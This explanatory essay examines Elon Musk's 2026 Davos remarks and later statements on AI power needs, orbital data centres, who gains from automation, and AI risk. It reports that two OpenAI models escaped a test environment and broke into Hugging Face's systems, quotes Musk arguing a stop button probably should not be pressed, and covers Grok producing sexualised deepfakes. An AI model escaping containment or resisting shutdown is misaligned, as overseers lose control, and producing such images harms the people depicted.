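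Musk said Tesla and SpaceX were each working towards making 100 GW of solar a year in the US, in about three years. If both succeed, their panels would add 40 to 50 GW of steady power a year and take 10 to 13 years to match current US use. In December Tesla still had the 100 GW target and planned a Texas factory project called Crystal Sun, according to Cailian Press's *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026), a Chinese record of Tesla's annual meeting.

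### Data centres in orbit

Musk's other answer to the power shortage was to put AI in orbit, where he expected it to be cheapest within three years.

Electricity is a small part of what AI costs. Suppose a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion, most of it for chips, and buys power at $60 per megawatt-hour. Its electricity costs about $530 million a year, or $2.6 billion over five years, which is about 5% of the total. Free sunlight in orbit could save no more than that, and the saving would have to pay for launching everything, for radiators and for chips that nobody can easily repair. Musk could answer that companies can't get a gigawatt on the ground soon enough at any ordinary price. That would be a good reason to go to space, but it wouldn't support his claim that space is the cheapest option.

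Later in January SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Musk's deadline runs until January 2029, so he may still be right. Liu (2026), in *特斯拉股东大会*, describes the Terafab as a joint project of Tesla and SpaceX. It will not help much by January 2029, because Modern Robotics & A.I. gives late 2028 as the target for volume production.

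### Who would get the gains?

Musk told Fink that the gains would naturally be broad because AI companies "will seek as many customers as they possibly can". He said AI was getting cheaper almost every month, and agreed with Fink that open models, which anyone can download, were widely available.

This is a good reason to expect wide use, but people can use a technology without earning anything from it. Suppose a translator earns $50,000 a year and spends $5,000 on things that AI can make. If AI cuts the price of those things by 90%, she saves $4,500 a year, but if it also takes all her work, she loses her $50,000 income. Even if robots cut the price of everything by 90%, she would still need $5,000 a year from another source to buy what her salary buys now.

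Recent models of automation give reasons to worry about her. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, the share of income that goes to owners of capital rises as machines take over tasks. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds that when tasks are complements, wages rise at first because better machines make people more productive, but the gain later disappears as people crowd into fewer tasks. In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), labour income as the last tasks that need people vanish depends on whether AI makes people better at the remaining tasks faster than it removes those tasks. These are models, not forecasts, but none of them supports the idea that gains spread by themselves.

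Musk could make a better argument from his claim to Fink that everyone on Earth would have a robot. A household that owns a robot owns some capital, and could use it to grow food, repair the house or look after a grandparent. How much this helps depends on the robot's price and on who owns the land and materials it works with, since a household without a garden couldn't grow much food even with a robot.

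The biggest gains might go to shareholders. CFi.CN reports that in December Musk said companies good at AI and robots could be worth more than the US economy. At the same meeting, he said the most likely future was "universal high income" rather than a basic income. Cailian Press mentions this alongside a proposal by Feng Ji, a Chinese game developer, to take part of the extra wealth created by AI and divide it equally among all citizens. Feng at least identifies a source for the money. A high income for everyone would require a similar scheme or very wide share ownership, and competition for customers doesn't provide either.

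### What would people do?

When Fink asked about human purpose, Musk replied that "nothing's perfect" and that people cannot have both work that has to be done and abundance for all. He added that if only some people can do the necessary work, the abundance will be narrow. *Elon Musk at Davos 2026* (Akram, 2026) merges these two remarks into an objection only to necessary work "by only some people". That version is easier to defend, because ten hours of necessary work a week, shared widely and paid well, would be compatible with a great deal of abundance.

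Since Davos, he has also left open the possibility that some work will remain necessary. In December he suggested that an Uber driver could manage a fleet of self-driving cars and a builder could lead a team of robots, and he expected Tesla to employ many more people. Phillips sees a contradiction between robots that outproduce humanity and Musk's promise of tens of thousands of jobs in Austin. There is little contradiction in the short run, since people have to build the first robots, but there would be one if the jobs were meant to last.

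But the best reply to Musk is that Fink asked what people would live for without necessary work, and Musk instead explained why that work might end. Many people would manage well without it. Retired people garden and sing in choirs, and people still play chess although computers beat them. Being needed by someone is harder to replace. Musk's examples of what a robot could do were watching over children and caring for elderly parents. Many people find that work exhausting and would be glad of help, but it is also where they are most needed.

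## What did Musk say about the dangers of AI?

At Davos, Musk said that AI and robots needed great care, but did not say what the danger was or what anyone should do about it. Later in 2026, he proposed that rival labs check each other's models and backed a slowdown, though he also argued against regulating new technology before it causes problems.

### The warning at Davos

In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Musk says that AI and robotics have their issues, that "we need to be very careful" with both, and that nobody wants to end up in a James Cameron film. He meant *The Terminator*, in which a military AI starts a nuclear war and robots hunt the survivors. He gave this warning in fewer than 60 words and went straight on to economic growth. Fink did not follow up on the warning.

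Musk also briefly qualified two of his claims about robots. He predicted that they would meet every human want "in the benign scenario", which implies that a less benign one is possible. He also said that anyone would want a robot to watch over their children, "assuming it's very safe".

Musk didn't specify what could go wrong. A robot might drop an elderly person because its hand fails, a person might use AI to make a weapon, or an AI might pursue its own aims against everyone's wishes. Ordinary product testing would help with the first danger but not much with the other two. Musk's choice of film suggests that he had hostile AI in mind. He didn't say whether he thought the benign scenario was nearly certain or had only even odds. He also didn't say what precautions Tesla and xAI were taking, or whether governments should make them do more.

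The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that sorts news about AI by whether it involves harm. Its page *Elon Musk Announces Plans to Commercialize Tesla's Humanoid Robots by 2027* classes the plan to sell Optimus to the public as an "AI hazard", meaning that it has harmed nobody yet but plausibly could. The label is not evidence about how safe Optimus is, because AI generated it from news articles and the sorting is inconsistent. The page carries a warning not to treat the label as the view of the OECD or its members. France 24's article about the sales plan counted as a hazard, while Capital's article on much the same news counted only as background.

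### Would Mars protect anyone from AI?

Musk wanted to spread life to other planets so that consciousness would survive "a natural disaster or a man-made disaster on Earth". The plan makes sense for an asteroid, which cannot hit Earth and Mars at once. It could also work if people used AI to start a nuclear war or release a virus, provided a Mars colony could manage without supplies from Earth.

A Mars colony would do much less to protect people from a hostile AI, which could follow them there. A radio signal takes less than half an hour to reach Mars. The colonists would depend on computers for air and water, and probably on robots for building, so hostile software could kill them more easily than it could kill villagers on Earth. If Musk launches AI data centres within a few years, as he told Fink he would, AI will also leave Earth before the colonists do.

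A self-sufficient town on Mars is also unlikely to be ready in time. Musk expects AI to be smarter than all of humanity by 2030 or 2031, and he told Fink that the planets align only every two years. That leaves at most three chances to send people and equipment before the end of 2031, which is hardly enough to build a town that can make its own medicines and computer chips. Mars might be useful insurance later in the century, but people would first have to get through the arrival of such an AI on Earth.

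### Better to be an optimist and wrong?

Musk ended by telling the audience that, for quality of life, it is generally better to be "an optimist and wrong rather than a pessimist and right". AFP, in a report carried by eNCA, called this a caveat.

Things go badly for both the optimist who is wrong and the pessimist who is right. If neither could have prevented it, the optimist was at least happier beforehand. A student waiting for exam results gains nothing from a week of dread. But sometimes pessimism leads people to take useful precautions, such as buying a smoke alarm that later helps them escape a fire.

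Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone if companies build it as fast as they can, and that a few years of extra safety work would halve the risk. Count a good future as 100, the same future after a delay as 98, and extinction as 0. The expected values are then

$$\text{fast: } 0.90 \times 100 = 90 \qquad\qquad \text{slow: } 0.95 \times 98 = 93.1$$

The delay is worth it, even though going fast would have turned out fine nine times out of ten. An unnecessary delay loses 2 points and people can speed up again afterwards, but if going fast ends badly, they lose everything and don't get another try. With these numbers, going fast is better only if its risk is below about 4%.

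The best defence of Musk is that he was talking about quality of life and may have meant only mood. Pessimism can also do harm. If the delay took away 10 points instead of 2, perhaps because many people died waiting for cures that AI would have found, the slow option would be worth only 85.5 and the fast option would be better. Gloomy people may also give up on precautions because they think nothing will help. These are good points, but anyone who wants to use them to decide how fast to build AI has to estimate the risk and the harm from delay.

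### What Fink could have asked about Grok

Fink never asked Musk what being careful meant at his own companies, though Grok was an obvious example to raise. On 29 December, according to Newswav, X gave users a feature for altering real photos. People used it to have Grok undress women and children in photos, and the resulting deepfakes (realistic fake images made with AI) spread across X.

Two estimates of how many sexualised images Grok had made came out on the day of the talk. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, put the number at 3 million in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the Center scaled up the results from a random sample of 20,000 images to the 4.6 million that Grok had generated. The figure for children is therefore based on only about 100 images in the sample,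 and chance alone could put it off by a fifth in either direction. The New York Times' *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) separately estimated that Grok had made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center's estimate for women was similar, at almost 2 million, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*.

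Fink may not have seen these numbers before he went on stage, but the scandal was weeks old. X had limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on 14 January, although the separate Grok app reportedly still undressed people. Ofcom, the British media regulator, was already investigating X. It can fine X up to 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

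Four days after the talk, the European Commission opened its own investigation. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), one issue is whether X assessed the risks of Grok's features before adding them to the site, a question Fink could have asked Musk.

Despite the January restrictions, Wired found in June that dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes were still available on Grok's website, including some of an elected American politician. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), which summarises Wired's findings, also reports that SpaceX put its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million in a filing for its stock market listing. Ofcom (2026) published an update on its Grok investigation in October, nine months after opening it.

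### From "summoning the demon" to the stop button

Musk used to sound much more worried. In 2014 he made his best-known remark on the subject, "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon," which is also the title of a July 2026 article that discusses it (Afifi-Sabet, 2026). In 2018 he called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, according to a Chinese report, 金融界's *马斯克称愿担AI致命风险，五年内AI将超人类智慧并带来全民富足* (2026). In March 2023 he signed an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, that asked labs to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. He has also put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 20% (Il Foglio, 2026).

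By July 2025, Musk sounded more resigned. *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) reported that he would still want to be around to see it.

Six months after Davos, The Economist's editor-in-chief, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked Musk many of the questions that Fink had not. Musk told her that AI could take him from "exhilaration to terror" in a single day, according to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*. He thought humans were unlikely to still be in control in ten years. In a transcript of the interview, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he said the risk was "not zero", but that he saw no way to stop AI and had decided to look on the bright side. He added that even if there were a stop button, "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome was abundance for all.

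This goes well beyond the optimistic mood of Davos, and the argument is weak. Survival is also the most likely outcome of one round of Russian roulette, where the chance of dying is one in six, or about 17%. That is within the range Musk used to give for AI. His case is stronger if the button would stop AI permanently, because people would then give up all of the abundance, not just a few years of it. But that still wouldn't justify developing AI at full speed.

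Minton Beddoes asked him whether he still believed in the 10 to 20% estimate. He answered that in the long run we're all dead and that the universe will end in a cold, thin soup. According to the summary on the website that published the transcript, he stood by the estimate, but only Minton Beddoes mentions the number. She then asked if he would board one of his own rockets with that chance of its blowing up. His recorded reply, "Yes, but you can't do anything about it", could mean that he would board or just that he took her point. Unlike a rocket passenger, people can't opt out of the risk while a few companies try out AI.

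### Rival labs as inspectors

Musk offered Minton Beddoes a concrete proposal, which he hadn't done at Davos. Leading labs, including Chinese ones, would get a week or two to inspect each other's new models before release, and would report any risks to the US and Chinese governments. He wanted this to start immediately, according to *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Musk wanted government to act only if a company was failing to deal with a problem that another had flagged, because he thought officials would struggle to judge the models themselves.

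Rivals have the expertise and a motive to find faults, but they also have a motive to exaggerate them, or to go easy on each other in the hope of the same treatment. A check before release also comes too late for some accidents. The week the interview appeared, OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test, two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

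Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, already shared information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, but they did not share unreleased models. xAI was not a member.

### Less regulation, but a slower pace

At the G20 meeting on 1 September, the US government urged other countries not to write new rules for AI. Musk, who spoke by video, said that the European Union's policy "inhibits progress", according to Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026). He argued that governments should allow new technology in principle and regulate it once problems appear, according to a Korean report, *머스크·저커버그, G20에 "AI 규제 풀고 데이터센터 늘려야"* (정, 2026). One of his reasons was that heavy rules favour established companies over startups, according to a forum post summarising the video, *Elon Musk Warns Against AI Regulation, Predicts 1 Billion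 Humanoid Robots* (SmokingJoe, 2026).

That is a reasonable approach to most products, because people can usually fix what goes wrong, but it can still cause harm. X restricted Grok's photo feature only after Grok had made millions of sexualised images. The approach would fail with an AI that kills everyone, because nobody would be left to regulate it.

Eleven days after the G20 speech, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down. "Dario is right," Musk wrote on X, as quoted in Gulf News' *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that Amodei wanted more time between major advances, rather than a halt, so that companies could test each model properly. Amodei also promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access employees have. OpenAI's chief executive,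 Sam Altman, made the same promise, but neither report mentions one from Musk.

Much of this can be reconciled. Someone can oppose stopping AI forever and still want it to arrive more slowly, and can oppose rules for new technology in general while wanting a few labs to hold back their most powerful models. Musk may also have changed his mind. He recorded the July interview before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which Amodei cited as a reason to slow down. But a change of mind can't be the whole explanation, because Musk argued against regulation to the G20 six weeks after the disclosure.

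His support for a slowdown is harder to reconcile with his claim in July that nothing could stop the momentum of AI. If the heads of three leading labs can agree to slow down, they have some control over that momentum. Waiting for problems before regulating also makes little sense for someone who thinks the first big problem could be impossible to recover from, unless he makes an exception for the most powerful AI. The reports of his G20 speech mention no exception.

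Self-interest could explain some of the shifts. The Economist noted that optimism suits Musk's businesses. Lighter European rules would help X, and a slowdown might help xAI, since Musk told Minton Beddoes that Anthropic was in the lead and a slower race would give his company time to catch up. He could still be right about all of it. But agreeing with Amodei on X didn't require the sacrifice that delaying a new version of Grok for safety tests would.
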